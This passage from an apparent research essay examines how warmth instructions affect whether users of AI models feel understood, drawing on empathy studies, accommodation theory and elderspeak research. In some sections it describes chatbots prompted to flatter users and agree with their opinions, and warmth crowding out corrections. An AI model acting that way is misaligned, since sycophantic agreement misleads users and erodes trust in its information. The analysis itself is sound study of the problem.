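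Users can learn from experience which phrases to discount, without doing this arithmetic. The calculation assumes that they already know how often the phrase appears, including in replies that miss the point. A new user doesn't know this, and may treat "that sounds hard" as they would if a friend said it, putting the chance that the assistant has understood at 0.67 when it is really 0.5. The account therefore predicts that warmth will reduce perceived understanding less on first use, and might even increase it. Any drop should appear later, as the user sees the same sympathy in good and bad answers alike. The later discussion of how much warmth to add, and for how long, covers whether perceived understanding falls over four weeks of use.

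### Templates that readers like

Language models seem to have a standard way of expressing sympathy. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven people with a background in psychology or a related field wrote 290 of the replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, prompted for an "appropriate and empathic response", produced 303. The researchers labelled each part of a reply with one of ten tactics, such as validation, advice, questioning or self-disclosure.

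The researchers found a sequence that fitted most of the models' replies. It can open with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that", followed by paraphrase and validation in any order. Next come advice and information, tied to the person's situation with more paraphrasing. The reply then alternates between encouragement and further advice. This template matched 83% to 90% of the model replies and 40% of the human ones. Because the researchers had derived the template from these same replies, they tested it again on 1,000 new posts with newer models. It matched 60% to 83% of the new model replies, but 6% of the most popular human comments on those posts.

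Readers nevertheless preferred the models' replies. The researchers showed 500 people four to eight replies each, without revealing who or what had written them. For the first set of posts, the models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy on a five-point scale, and the human replies averaged 3.71.

*Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of emotional support for verbal harassment, found a similar preference on a measure closer to perceived responsiveness. Participants felt more heard after replies from language models (5.43) than from human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39). They also reported lower well-being after the experts' replies than after the non-experts'. The researchers suggest this may be because the experts' tone was less supportive.

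These results rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which people rate a reply lower because it follows a formula. They are compatible with the probability illustration, since someone who reads a handful of replies from mixed sources has little chance to learn what a model always writes. But they don't support it, because the ratings would look the same if people liked reassurance and never learned to discount it. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable after multiple interactions but didn't test this.

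Another reason for the high ratings may be that a templated reply can still depend partly on the post. Between 95% and 100% of the models' replies contained a paraphrase, so the presence of one is little evidence that the model has grasped the problem, but its content can still be specific to the post. The researchers' definition covers specific restatements as well as lines such as "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed", which would suit many posts. Only a restatement with details that are hard to get right by accident would be as informative as the paraphrase in the illustration.

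### The same sympathy, turn after turn

If users learn to discount routine sympathy, the effect should be easier to find in longer conversations. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ten tactics in 322 conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. When a model used a tactic in one turn, it repeated it in the next with a probability of 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27 for human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations. The models also asked questions less often, in 25% to 34% of turns compared with 42% for humans. All three models are old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

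Users had rated 69 of the conversations. Those who saw more repetition tended to be less willing to use the assistant again (a correlation of −0.29). Repetition also correlated negatively with engagement, success at the task and having had a positive interaction, but none of these three correlations was statistically significant. The first correlation would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes, so this is weak evidence that repetition put users off.

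Zhan and colleagues then trained small models to vary their tactics. The training rewarded empathic replies and added a bonus when the mix of tactics differed from the previous turn's. With the best version, a 4-billion-parameter model repeated itself 26% less, and empathy scores rose by an average of 25% across two model sizes. A language model did the scoring, so we don't know whether users would feel better understood. A model could also vary its tactics without responding to what the user wrote, for example by switching from validation to advice to questions in a fixed order.

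Asking questions can help an assistant adapt to a particular person. *PAIR* (2026) tested a conversational agent that estimated users' emotional states. Participants felt understood when it clarified their situation and acknowledged their emotion before giving advice. Fourteen of them valued its clarifying and follow-up questions, though one participant found that the questions weren't on "the right track". Ratings of understanding averaged 5.45 out of 7 and had little to do with how accurate the agent's hidden numerical estimates were. Participants could only judge what the conversation conveyed, which fits Reis and Shaver's emphasis on interpretation. Mood improved less in sessions where users had to correct the agent.

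Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *MATE*, studied when sympathy stops seeming responsive. In their first study, 29 young Koreans chatted with GPT-4o in three stages of about 15 minutes each, working through 33 increasingly personal questions from the Fast Friends procedure. The chatbot answered the questions too. After each stage, participants rated how close they felt to it, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

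In the interviews, participants often described the chatbot's validation as generic. One person told it that staying at home during the pandemic had left them depressed and that the time they took off afterwards was difficult too. The chatbot replied that they had been through a lot, said it was glad they were enjoying their club activities, and suggested moving on to the next question. Another participant accused it of "Just picking keywords from what I said". Any single reply looked empathic enough, but people noticed the problem over several turns, when the same validation followed quite different disclosures, as the probability account predicts.

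Yet participants felt closer to the chatbot after every stage. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the cumulative effect of disclosure. That matches the diary studies, where disclosing more went with feeling closer even after the researchers accounted for perceived responsiveness. A developer who measured only closeness would have missed the complaints. The study didn't track ratings of understanding, so we don't know whether they fell as closeness rose. It shows that people can notice non-contingent sympathy within an hour, but it doesn't show how much of that sympathy a warmth instruction adds, because it didn't compare the default model with one told to be warm.

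In a second study with 53 new participants, the researchers tried to fix the problem with a prompt. Before sending each reply, the model criticised its draft and rewrote it to sound more conversational, keeping expressions of empathy only where the user's concern suited the persona. After the first stage, participants felt closer to the chatbot than those in the first study had (2.87 against 2.26 on a seven-point scale), but by the third stage the difference was no longer significant.

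The replies had become less formal, but they also contained 72% more markers of agreement, and participants now complained of too much positivity. One called the chatbot "almost too inhumanly positive". The complaint was most common when the researchers had given the chatbot a personality like the participant's own, with 10 of 16 people making it, compared with 1 of 13 in the first study. The two studies used different people and the prompt changed several things at once, so the cause isn't clear.

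An automatic measure of empathy that scores one reply at a time didn't detect these complaints. Hong and colleagues used it to score the conversations of 20 participants who had found the chatbot's empathy hollow, unconditional or too positive, and 9 who had found it well judged. The scores didn't differ reliably between the two groups.

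## Over-accommodation: adjustment that the recipient finds excessive

Some of Hong and colleagues' participants complained that their chatbot was too positive. They were describing how its replies suited them personally, and another user might welcome the same words. Communication accommodation theory explains how such mismatches arise. Researchers have developed it over about 50 years, mostly by studying how people talk across differences of language, age or status.

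### Convergence, divergence and maintenance

Speakers converge when they adapt to the other person's speech, for example in accent, speed, pauses or length of turns. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) cites a travel agent who shifted her pronunciation towards each client's, across a range of social classes. Speakers diverge when they emphasize differences from the other person's speech. In one experiment, an interviewer with a very English accent asked people in a Welsh class why they were learning a "dying language". They answered in broader Welsh accents, and one woman, after a silence, conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. Maintenance means keeping one's usual style whoever is listening.

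People usually respond well to convergence. Giles and colleagues explain this partly by people's tendency to like those who resemble them. A speaker who converges is also easier to understand and predict, and seems more supportive. In one study, people felt closer to a man who spoke at their own speed and were more likely to agree to help him.

Good adjustment sometimes means speaking differently from the other person rather than copying them. A parent may speak softly to calm a screaming child, for example. An assistant that replies warmly to a curt user does something similar, but whether the user appreciates it depends on what they wanted from the exchange.

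### The recipient decides what is too much

Later research therefore paid more attention to the listener. *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research* (Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles, 2025) describes over-accommodation as communication that goes beyond what the recipient considers appropriate, and under-accommodation as communication that falls short of what the recipient needs or wants. The recipient's judgement determines the classification, so no behaviour is inherently either type.

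An active older person may find it demeaning when a younger one calls them "dear", while a frail person who depends on care may find it kind. Giles (2016), in *The "Dark Side" of CAT*, adds that the same act can be both over-accommodation and under-accommodation. An older patient whose nurse uses their first name may find the nurse too familiar, which is over-accommodation, or not respectful enough, which is under-accommodation. To measure over-accommodation, a developer has to ask recipients how they felt about endearments rather than count them in a transcript.

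Fowler and colleagues built a questionnaire about how speakers adjust to their listeners. They gathered about 500 items from earlier research, cut them to 90, and tested these on 416 people, who each described how a particular friend, older relative, supervisor, instructor or health worker talked to them. The final 62 items form six scales. Four cover what the speaker does: matching the listener's style, making things easy to understand, managing the conversation to suit the listener, and controlling it. The other two measure whether the listener thought the speaker adjusted well (accommodation) or badly (nonaccommodation). Nonaccommodation includes being condescending and treating someone as if they "needed handling with kid gloves".

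In a second study, 398 people rated someone they had recently talked to. The more accommodating they found this person, the higher they rated them for "communicative responsiveness" (a correlation of 0.67), while nonaccommodation was linked to lower ratings (−0.47). Managing the conversation to suit the listener was more closely related to responsiveness (0.67) than matching their style was (0.54). However, the responsiveness scale measures a general talent for comforting people, which differs from making someone feel understood in a particular conversation. The same people supplied all the ratings, so liking the partner could have raised several scores at once.

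The questionnaire has no separate scales for over- and under-accommodation. An assistant that gives users too much sympathy and one that ignores their questions could get the same nonaccommodation score, so a developer would need to look at individual items to tell them apart. The accommodation scale also includes items about having good intentions and trying to be helpful. A warm assistant might score well on those even when it doesn't address what the user said.

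### Adjusting to a category

People often over-accommodate while trying to help. According to Giles, a common cause is that the speaker adjusts to a stereotype of the listener's group. The speaker notices a cue, such as grey hair, a hospital gown or a tearful voice, classes the listener as old, ill or upset, and adopts a manner that would suit a typical member of that category. If a patient gives a precise account of their medication and the nurse answers loudly and slowly, the patient can tell that the nurse would have spoken that way whatever the patient said.

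An experiment by Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire, which Giles and colleagues describe, shows that speakers who adjust to someone's social category can fail to match how that person speaks. Speakers of higher and lower status began by sounding much alike. The lower-status speakers then shifted towards the faster speech and more standard accent that people associate with high status, while the higher-status speakers shifted the other way. Both groups were trying to converge, but they ended up sounding less alike.

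Over- and under-accommodation can also occur in the same reply, because speakers adjust several things at once. Accommodation researchers distinguish the content of a conversation, which they call field, from its interpersonal side, or tenor, which includes politeness and attention to feelings. A speaker can overdo tenor while neglecting field, as in the warm reply in the clinic example.

People may be bothered more by missing content than by excessive warmth. Giles cites a study in which college students recalled conversations where someone had adjusted badly to them, and 90% of their examples were of under-accommodation, or too little adjustment. Students are rarely the targets of patronising speech, so the figure may not hold for other groups. Still, when users complain about a warm assistant, a developer should check whether they object to the warmth or to a lack of help.

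### Speech to older adults

Most of the evidence on over-accommodation concerns elderspeak, which is speech to older adults that resembles speech to small children. Typical features are exaggerated pitch, slow delivery, simple sentences, endearments such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you", as in "Shall we take our pill?"

In 1986 Ellen Ryan, Howard Giles and colleagues proposed the communication predicament model to explain how elderspeak arises and how it affects people. La Tourette (1999), in *Elderly respondents' perceptions of patronizing speech by service providers toward elderly adults*, describes the steps. A younger person notices signs of age, thinks of stereotypes of frailty or confusion, and simplifies their speech to match. This leaves the older person few chances to show what they can do. If they go along with it, they seem to confirm the stereotype, and the younger person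 continues. Over time the older person may lose confidence and withdraw. If they object, they may break the pattern, or the younger person may decide they are bad-tempered.

Susan Kemper, a psychologist who specialises in ageing, tested the early steps by pairing young speakers with older listeners who had to follow directions on a map. *Elderspeak*, a University of Kansas guide written with Kemper, reports that the listeners never interrupted or showed any difficulty. The young speakers still used elderspeak, so they must have been responding to the listeners' age or to their own expectations. The later steps had much less support when La Tourette reviewed the research, because hardly anyone had studied the psychological consequences.

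Several experiments suggest that elderspeak makes a speaker seem less respectful and no kinder, despite its obvious signs of affection. For *Evaluative Perceptions of Patronizing Speech Addressed to Elders* (Ryan, Bourhis and Knops, 1991), 186 adults read a conversation between a nurse and a 76-year-old nursing home resident. They judged the nurse who used patronising speech to be less respectful, less competent and less nurturing than the neutral nurse. In *Patronizing the Old* (Ryan, Hamilton and See, 1994), 80 younger and 71 older adults heard a recorded conversation, so that the researchers could test whether a caring tone made up for the lack of respect. Listeners rated the caregiver who used baby talk lower for respect and competence, and no higher for nurturance.

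In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* (Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues, 2026), 45 hospital patients in Germany, with an average age of 82, watched two videos of the same care scenes, one in neutral language and one in elderspeak. Forty preferred the neutral version, one preferred elderspeak, and four had no preference. Asked whether they would feel disrespected, patients rated the neutral version 1.16 out of 5 on average and elderspeak 3.96. In their own words, 19 described the neutral speech as warm or friendly, and 11 described the elderspeak as cold or inappropriate.

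That result shows that endearments don't guarantee an impression of warmth, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the elderspeak video combined them with informal address, "we" for "you", and loud, slow, exaggerated speech. Each patient also saw both versions, which may have sharpened the contrast.

La Tourette's own experiment suggests that endearments can also fail to convey familiarity. She showed 100 older women, 38 of them in nursing homes, two videotaped conversations between a nurse and an older woman. When the nurse spoke neutrally, the viewers rated her more favourably and assumed that she and the woman knew each other better. They may have reasoned that someone who knew the woman wouldn't address her with endearments.

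If the problem is poor fit, elderspeak should seem worse when the listener is alert than when they are confused. The evidence for this is mixed. Ryan, Bourhis and Knops told some readers that the resident was alert and others that the resident was forgetful, and La Tourette notes that both groups judged the patronising nurse equally harshly. Some observers may think that nobody should talk to an adult as if to a child, whatever the adult's condition. However, a 1995 study by Ryan and others found that people objected less when the resident was confused.

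### Which features help

Elderspeak combines many features, and some of them may be useful. *Perceptions of overaccomodation used by nurses in communication with the elderly* (Edwards and Noller, 1993) compared how elderly people, nursing students and psychology students judged nurses' speech. According to La Tourette, the study used six videos in which the nurse gave the same message but added a touch on the shoulder, an endearment ("sweetie") or a high-pitched voice, alone or in pairs. All three groups found the combination of endearment and high pitch the most patronising. The elderly participants judged both this combination and that of endearment and touch less harshly than the students did.

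Kemper and Harden (1999) varied the features of elderspeak separately to study their effects on comprehension. Listeners followed spoken instructions to reproduce a route drawn on a map, a task also used in *The effects of practicing speech accommodations to older adults* (Kemper, Othick and colleagues, 1998). Older listeners did better when the instructions had fewer subordinate clauses and when the speaker elaborated on the important information. High pitch, slow speech and shorter sentences didn't improve their performance, and the listeners reported more difficulty understanding.

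Findings on sentence length are less settled than those on pitch. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) cites other work in which shorter and simpler sentences made directions easier to follow. *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020) reviewed 83 articles and found that results on comprehension depend partly on how researchers define elderspeak and which features they vary.

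Listeners in Kemper's map experiments repeatedly found the right place on the map but worried that they had misunderstood their partner. The speaker's manner may have led them to think they were struggling. A developer who tests only whether users complete a task could miss a similar loss of confidence.

García argues that combinations of features make speech patronising. Simple grammar in a neutral voice may seem like practical help, but the same grammar with exaggerated pitch suggests that the speaker thinks the listener is incapable. García offers this as a hypothesis for future experiments, though it fits Edwards and Noller's finding about endearments and high pitch. If the hypothesis holds for an assistant, a basic explanation could be acceptable alone but seem condescending next to praise for asking.

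### Recipients who welcome it

Some older people like elderspeak. Giles and colleagues describe research in institutions where nurses used baby talk with residents regardless of their abilities. Residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning, while much less able residents found it comforting. La Tourette cites a survey of older people living in the community in which 59% said others had spoken to them in a patronising way. Only 13% said it happened often, and 11% found it helpful.

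Familiarity may also change what a phrase means. One of Friedland and colleagues' patients said that a nurse could say "my dear" once they had known each other a long time, "but not at the beginning". The one patient who preferred elderspeak said that it made them feel comfortable and that they trusted the nurse.

La Tourette found no evidence that people get used to patronising speech. The nursing home residents in the experiment rated it about as low as women living in the community did, and those who had lived in a home for longer were no more tolerant. This conflicts with the University of Kansas guide, which states that residents no longer take offence because they hear elderspeak so often. With only 38 residents, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that users who don't complain have come to like an assistant's manner.

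### Three users of a warm assistant

A developer who writes "be warm, caring and encouraging" into a system prompt has to imagine a user who would benefit, perhaps someone nervous, sad or short of confidence. The instruction adjusts the assistant to this imagined user, whom real users resemble to different degrees. The following cases are invented, and the judgements about them are predictions from accommodation theory.

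Someone asks how to keep the top row of a Google Sheets spreadsheet visible while scrolling. A plain assistant replies, "Open the View menu, choose Freeze, then 1 row." A warm one replies, "Great question! Spreadsheets can feel overwhelming, but you're doing amazingly. Open the View menu, choose Freeze, then 1 row. You've got this!"

The warm reply suits an anxious beginner, but this user gave no sign of anxiety. They only asked about a menu, so telling them they are doing amazingly is a little like saying "good job!" to an adult for lifting an arm, as a caregiver does in one of García's examples. Only the manner is excessive, since the instructions are correct and complete. Many users would barely notice the extra warmth, and some would enjoy it. Participants in the *Mind the Style* experiment preferred a friendly guide to a curt one for a practical task like this one.

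A user writes, "My father died on Sunday. We hadn't spoken in eleven years and mostly I feel relieved. Do I have to go to the funeral?" The warm assistant replies, "I'm so sorry for your heartbreaking loss. Your dad's love will always be with you, and it's okay to cry. I'm here for you."

Every sentence in the reply would suit a typical mourner, but this user gets consolation for a sadness they haven't expressed and no answer to their question. The reply therefore over-accommodates in manner and under-accommodates to their need. It could also make them feel that relief is the wrong reaction. A better reply would still be warm but would respond to the feeling the user described: "No, you don't have to go. Relief makes sense after eleven years without contact. Is there anyone you'd want to be there for?"

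If the user had written "My dad died on Sunday and I can't stop crying", much of the first reply would have been appropriate. Bereaved people probably resemble the user the developer imagined more often than people with spreadsheet questions do, so an instruction to be warm is more likely to help them, though a misjudged reply can also hurt them more.

An irritated database administrator writes, "I've already run VACUUM and rebuilt the index, and Postgres STILL scans the whole table. Which setting controls the assumed cost of a random read?" Postgres is a database program, and VACUUM is one of its routine clean-up commands. The warm assistant replies, "I completely understand how frustrating this must be! Let's work through it together. Have you tried VACUUM? It's a handy command that tidies up your tables."

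The assistant has noticed the irritation and classed the administrator as an upset customer. It then sympathises at length, explains a command that the administrator obviously knows, suggests a step they have already taken and leaves out the answer. The administrator would probably prefer this reply: "It's random_page_cost. The default is 4, and people often lower it to about 1.1 for solid-state drives. You can try it in one session first and compare the query plans."

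This reply converges on the administrator's brevity and technical vocabulary but not on their temper. People often mix convergence and divergence. Giles and colleagues cite a study in which women talking with men became more like them in how often they interrupted but less like them in how much they laughed. The assistant could still acknowledge the irritation with a remark specific to the message, such as "You've ruled out the usual causes."

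A capable model with a warmth instruction may well avoid the worst of these replies, because it processes the user's message as well as the prompt. It might answer the administrator's question correctly and add only one unnecessary sentence of sympathy. The instruction still pushes it towards the same manner with all three users, though how strongly depends on the model and the wording.

### What carries over from people to software

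These studies of elderspeak all involved human speakers, and parts of the explanation may not apply to an assistant.

The predicament model depends on a social category. Older people object to elderspeak partly because it implies that age has made them incompetent. An assistant that is equally warm with everyone doesn't categorise people, and the theory calls this maintenance. Users can still find its manner excessive, since over-accommodation depends on the recipient's judgement. But someone who knows that everybody gets the same praise has less reason to feel that they are being treated as slow or fragile. An assistant could cause the same offence as elderspeak if it simplified its answers because someone's writing suggested they were old.

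The downward spiral in the predicament model also depends on a difference in power. Nursing home residents rely on the staff who patronise them, so objecting is risky. Most users can close the window or tell an assistant to stop, and Kirk and colleagues found that models with a prompted persona changed their manner considerably when simulated users asked them to. A similar gradual loss of confidence therefore seems unlikely for most users, though someone who relies heavily on an assistant may be more at risk.

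Who usually adjusts to whom may matter more. Giles and colleagues report that people with less power tend to adjust more. In Taiwan, for example, salespeople converged towards customers' language more than customers did towards theirs. Users may likewise expect an assistant to adapt to them. If it stays effusive when they are brief, they may see this as poor service even if they don't feel patronised.

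Balsis and Carpenter's *Evaluations of elderspeak in a caregiving context* found that 188 observers judged people who used elderspeak negatively, whatever the speaker's age and whether or not the speaker was related to the listener. The patients in Friedland and colleagues' study were more forgiving of a nurse they knew and trusted, perhaps because they were imagining themselves in the conversation. An assistant that is talking to a new user, or that has no memory of earlier conversations, has no shared history to justify an endearment.

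A text assistant also has no voice, and exaggerated speech is prominent in the evidence. All 45 of Friedland and colleagues' patients noticed it, and the most patronising of Edwards and Noller's videos included high pitch. The results therefore probably apply more closely to assistants that speak aloud. Emojis and exclamation marks might have a similar effect in writing, but these experiments didn't test them.

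How users judge an assistant also depends on whether they think software can mean well or look down on them. But they can notice a mismatch without assuming anything about its intentions, and even when no stereotype, difference in status or human speaker is involved. The administrator can see that the assistant suggested a step they had just ruled out, and the user who felt relieved can see that it consoled them for something else.

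An experiment could test whether this mismatch makes added warmth backfire. Researchers could recruit some people who want reassurance and others who want a quick answer, randomly assign members of each group to the default model or the version with a warmth instruction, and have them rate the assistant on Fowler and colleagues' nonaccommodation items. If the mismatch is the cause, the instruction should raise nonaccommodation scores mainly among people who want a quick answer. A similar rise in both groups would point to a general dislike of the added warmth, and no rise in either would count against applying the concept of over-accommodation to assistants.

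## What users take the warmth to mean

People who notice that a reply doesn't fit their situation often ask why the speaker chose it. The motive they infer can change how much they value a kind remark. "You're doing so well" may be encouraging from a teacher but insulting from a colleague who seems to think you are slow. Users of an assistant may wonder about the software's motives or those of the company that wrote its persona.

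### Judging a speaker's motives

In *The "Dark Side" of CAT*, a chapter in a book that Giles edited, the communication researcher Jessica Gasiorek reports that people judge badly adjusted speech less harshly when they think the speaker made a mistake or was trying to help. They judge it more harshly when they think the speaker wanted to hurt them or appear superior. In 2015 Gasiorek and Giles suggested that the same behaviour seems less well adjusted to someone who suspects a worse motive. If so, a user who suspects a sales tactic will find an endearment more excessive than one who assumes good intentions will.

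The motives people infer are also associated with how they respond. Gasiorek found that people who suspected a bad motive were more likely to break off the conversation or show displeasure, and less likely to play along. In another study, Gasiorek asked people to recall a conversation in which someone had adjusted badly to them. Those told to take the other person's perspective rated that person's communication as more accommodating.

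Repeated lapses are harder to excuse as oversights than a single one. In *The Effects of Accumulated Underaccommodation on Perceptions of Underaccommodative Communication and Speakers* (Gasiorek and Dragojevic, 2017), 179 people completed three map tasks by following directions that left out necessary information. As the incomplete directions accumulated, participants inferred less positive motives behind them. Their inferences on each task contributed to their overall judgement of the speaker and the directions.

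These map tasks involved under-accommodation, or too little adjustment, whereas excess warmth is usually over-accommodation. Missing directions can ruin a task, while an unnecessary compliment takes a second to read. Gasiorek adds that patronising speech can imply that the listener is incompetent, while an explanation with gaps may imply that the listener is more capable than they are. We therefore can't assume that users think worse of an assistant's motives each time it says "Great question!". The finding applies more directly to warm replies that leave out the answer, like the one the database administrator got.

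### The discounting argument

Users may have a particular reason to doubt an assistant's kindness. The argument goes like this:

1. Warmth is evidence of care only if the speaker could have withheld it.
2. Users believe that an assistant's warmth is scripted, so it would appear whether or not anyone cared about them.
3. Users therefore discount the warmth as a sign of care.

The first premise applies the earlier probability example to caring instead of understanding. A kind phrase is evidence of care to the extent that speakers who don't care use it less often than those who do. A scripted phrase can still be evidence of something else. For example, a hotel that trains its staff to greet guests warmly probably wants guests to be comfortable, even though the greeting is weak evidence of how the receptionist feels.

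Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, found that people do treat kind words as weaker evidence when the sender had help producing them. In their first study, 119 people read a text message from an imaginary friend, John, who either apologised for his bad advice or blamed the reader for theirs. Some of them also saw a label stating that John had written parts of the message with the help of AI. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person (*w*) and a cold person (*c*) would be to communicate like this. The researchers combined the two ratings into a score:

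*w* / (*w* + *c*)

A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help the reader tell a warm person from a cold one. The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label stopped it from being evidence of warmth. The blaming message rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but this change wasn't statistically significant.

In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale. The AI label lowered his rating from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked the reader and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised, but made no reliable difference when he boasted or blamed the reader. A general dislike of AI use should have lowered his ratings for all four messages. Asked why he had used AI, participants most often guessed that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons the researchers coded concerned bad character. Participants seem to have seen the labelled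 messages as weak evidence of warmth rather than as signs of coldness.

However, John could have written the message himself, and the label makes readers wonder how much of it reflects his feelings. When an assistant speaks for itself, there is no human sender. Khadpe and colleagues' results support the general principle in the first premise, but they don't show that people discount an assistant's own thanks or sympathy.

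There is less evidence for the second premise. None of these experiments asked users whether they thought a prompt had told the assistant to be warm, and users of most products never see the prompt. Some users don't think the assistant's behaviour is scripted. In the experiment in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), a chatbot had instructions to agree with whatever opinion the user expressed. One man noticed that it agreed with him, but thought this was because he was making good points and not because of its programming.

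Calling the warmth "scripted" is also only partly accurate, since the model writes each sentence after processing the user's message. Users who know this could reasonably treat a specific expression of sympathy as a response to them, while ignoring a stock greeting.

### Responding to a machine anyway

Even if both premises are true, users may not draw the conclusion. The most serious objection to the discounting argument is that people respond socially to machines they know to be machines. Clifford Nass and other researchers developed this idea in the 1990s under the name "Computers Are Social Actors", proposing that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers without thinking. Sun and Wang cite research in which people responded about as favourably to compliments from a computer as to compliments from a person. If such reactions are automatic, users can enjoy an assistant's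 warmth without believing that it cares about them.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested how much people's beliefs about their partner matter. For about 15 minutes, 492 university students exchanged written answers to a series of questions with a supposed partner. The partner's answers came either from real people or from PaLM 2, a Google language model that played fictional students. The researchers had collected all of these answers in advance, so they did not depend on what the participant wrote. Participants rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles.

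In the first study, all participants believed their partner was human. After personal questions, they felt closer to the model's characters than to the real people (4.48 versus 3.85). The model's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and social life, and the researchers think this self-disclosure explains the difference. After small talk, there was no reliable difference in closeness.

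The second study used only the personal questions, and the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI, whether or not this was true. Those participants felt less close to their partner than people who believed the partner was human (3.72 against 4.17). The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this claim, as they imply that the AI's lead shrank from 0.63 points under the human label to about 0.05 under the AI label, but the test of whether the label changed the lead wasn't significant (*p* = 0.155). The experiment is better evidence that an AI label lowers closeness in general than that the AI's advantage depends on hiding what it is.

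The label also left most of the growth in closeness intact. Closeness rose by 1.03 points among people who thought they were talking to an AI and by 1.21 among those who thought they were talking to a human. These gains differ by 0.18 points, which suggests that about 0.27 of the final 0.45-point gap existed before the main questions began. The label therefore seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it reduced the effect of the partner's answers, whereas discounting should mainly reduce that effect.

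Differences in effort may explain part of the remaining gap. People who thought their partner was an AI wrote less (182 words on average, compared with 198), and people who wrote less tended to feel less close. Those who thought they were talking to an AI may have been less interested in the conversation without judging the partner insincere.

The label may matter more when people judge whether someone has understood them. Kleinert and colleagues cite a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak on whether AI can help people feel heard. People who had described an emotional situation preferred AI replies to human ones, but the preference reversed once they realised an AI had written the reply.

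This evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of the discounting argument, in which warmth from a known machine can make people feel closer to it, but they probably give it less weight than the same words from a person. That doesn't explain why a warm assistant would seem less responsive than the default model, because users know that both are AI. If they ignored the added warmth, the two versions should get similar ratings, though the warm one might do slightly worse because its sympathy is less selective. A larger drop would have to come from something else, such as users suspecting a bad motive behind the warm manner.

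### Compliments that come with agreement

Sun and Wang tested a combination of behaviours that could create this suspicion. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. They told the chatbot either to be warm and use praise, such as "That's an excellent point!", or to stay neutral and avoid praise and emotion. They also told each version either to side with the user's opinion or to keep presenting both sides. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale, using items such as whether it was "pretending something just to please its users" (scored in reverse).

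| Manner | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Siding with the user made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Users trusted a chatbot more when it seemed more authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasing signal at face value but suspect a strategy when several come together.

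Participants' comments support this explanation. Among those whose chatbot praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism. One called the chatbot "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man". The man who thought the chatbot agreed because his arguments were good had used the neutral version, whose agreement could pass for a considered opinion because it came without praise.

The numerical evidence is modest. The reversal was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), but Sun and Wang's standard errors suggest that neither difference would be significant alone. Participants also rated the two chatbots almost the same on a scale of qualities such as "warm", "friendly" and "complimentary", giving the complimentary one 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. The neutral prompt ruled out praise and emotion, so that chatbot may have been cooler than a default model.

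Compliments alone didn't make the chatbot seem fake. Averaged over both stances, the complimentary version scored 3.79 for authenticity and the neutral version 3.90. Compliments also gave people a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 versus 3.56), which was associated with greater trust. Several participants liked a chatbot that acknowledged their view and then offered a different one. Praise may be easier to believe from a chatbot that also disagrees at times.

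### Script, flattery or pity

The user who asked how to freeze a spreadsheet row and was told "you're doing amazingly" could explain the remark in at least three ways. Each explanation would lead to different complaints and call for a different remedy.

The user may take a warm remark as part of a script that everyone gets. The remark then gives no evidence of care, but it doesn't offend. Adding more such remarks should do little for ratings of care, while a remark that draws on the details of the user's message should still count as evidence. Hong and colleagues' participant who accused the chatbot of just picking out keywords seems to have taken its sympathy for a script. Users who think the warmth is scripted have no particular reason to doubt the assistant's facts, so they should still trust its information.

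A user who takes a warm remark as flattery assumes that someone wants to please them, perhaps to keep them using the product. This should make them doubt the advice as well as the praise, because an assistant built to please might also distort the facts. Their suspicion should be strongest when the assistant also agrees with everything, and should ease when it criticises part of their plan. Sun and Wang's results fit this pattern. Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment fits it less well, because stock praise made the assistant less persuasive without reducing trust in it.

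A warm remark can also seem like pity, if the user thinks the assistant sees them as anxious or incapable. Unlike a flattered user, a pitied one may believe the kindness is sincere and still resent it. Ratings of sincerity could therefore stay high while the user feels less respected, which would lower the validation part of perceived responsiveness. Users who are confident about the task will probably object most, while those who doubt they can do it may be grateful. To avoid seeming to pity users, the assistant would have to treat them as capable, for example by leaving out encouragement they haven't asked for, rather than disagree with them more often.

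The evidence that people take warmth as pity comes mainly from research on speech to older adults. Users may suspect pity less often from software than from a person, unless the assistant seems to have singled them out.

A general questionnaire on responsiveness can't separate these explanations, because any of them could lower the score. A developer would have to ask users directly whether the warmth seemed routine, insincere or condescending.

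## What added warmth displaces: content, challenge and accuracy

Users may dislike an assistant's warmth even when its answers are good. But an instruction to be warm can also change the answers. Reassurance may replace a detail, question or correction that the user needed, which makes the assistant less responsive whether or not the user notices.

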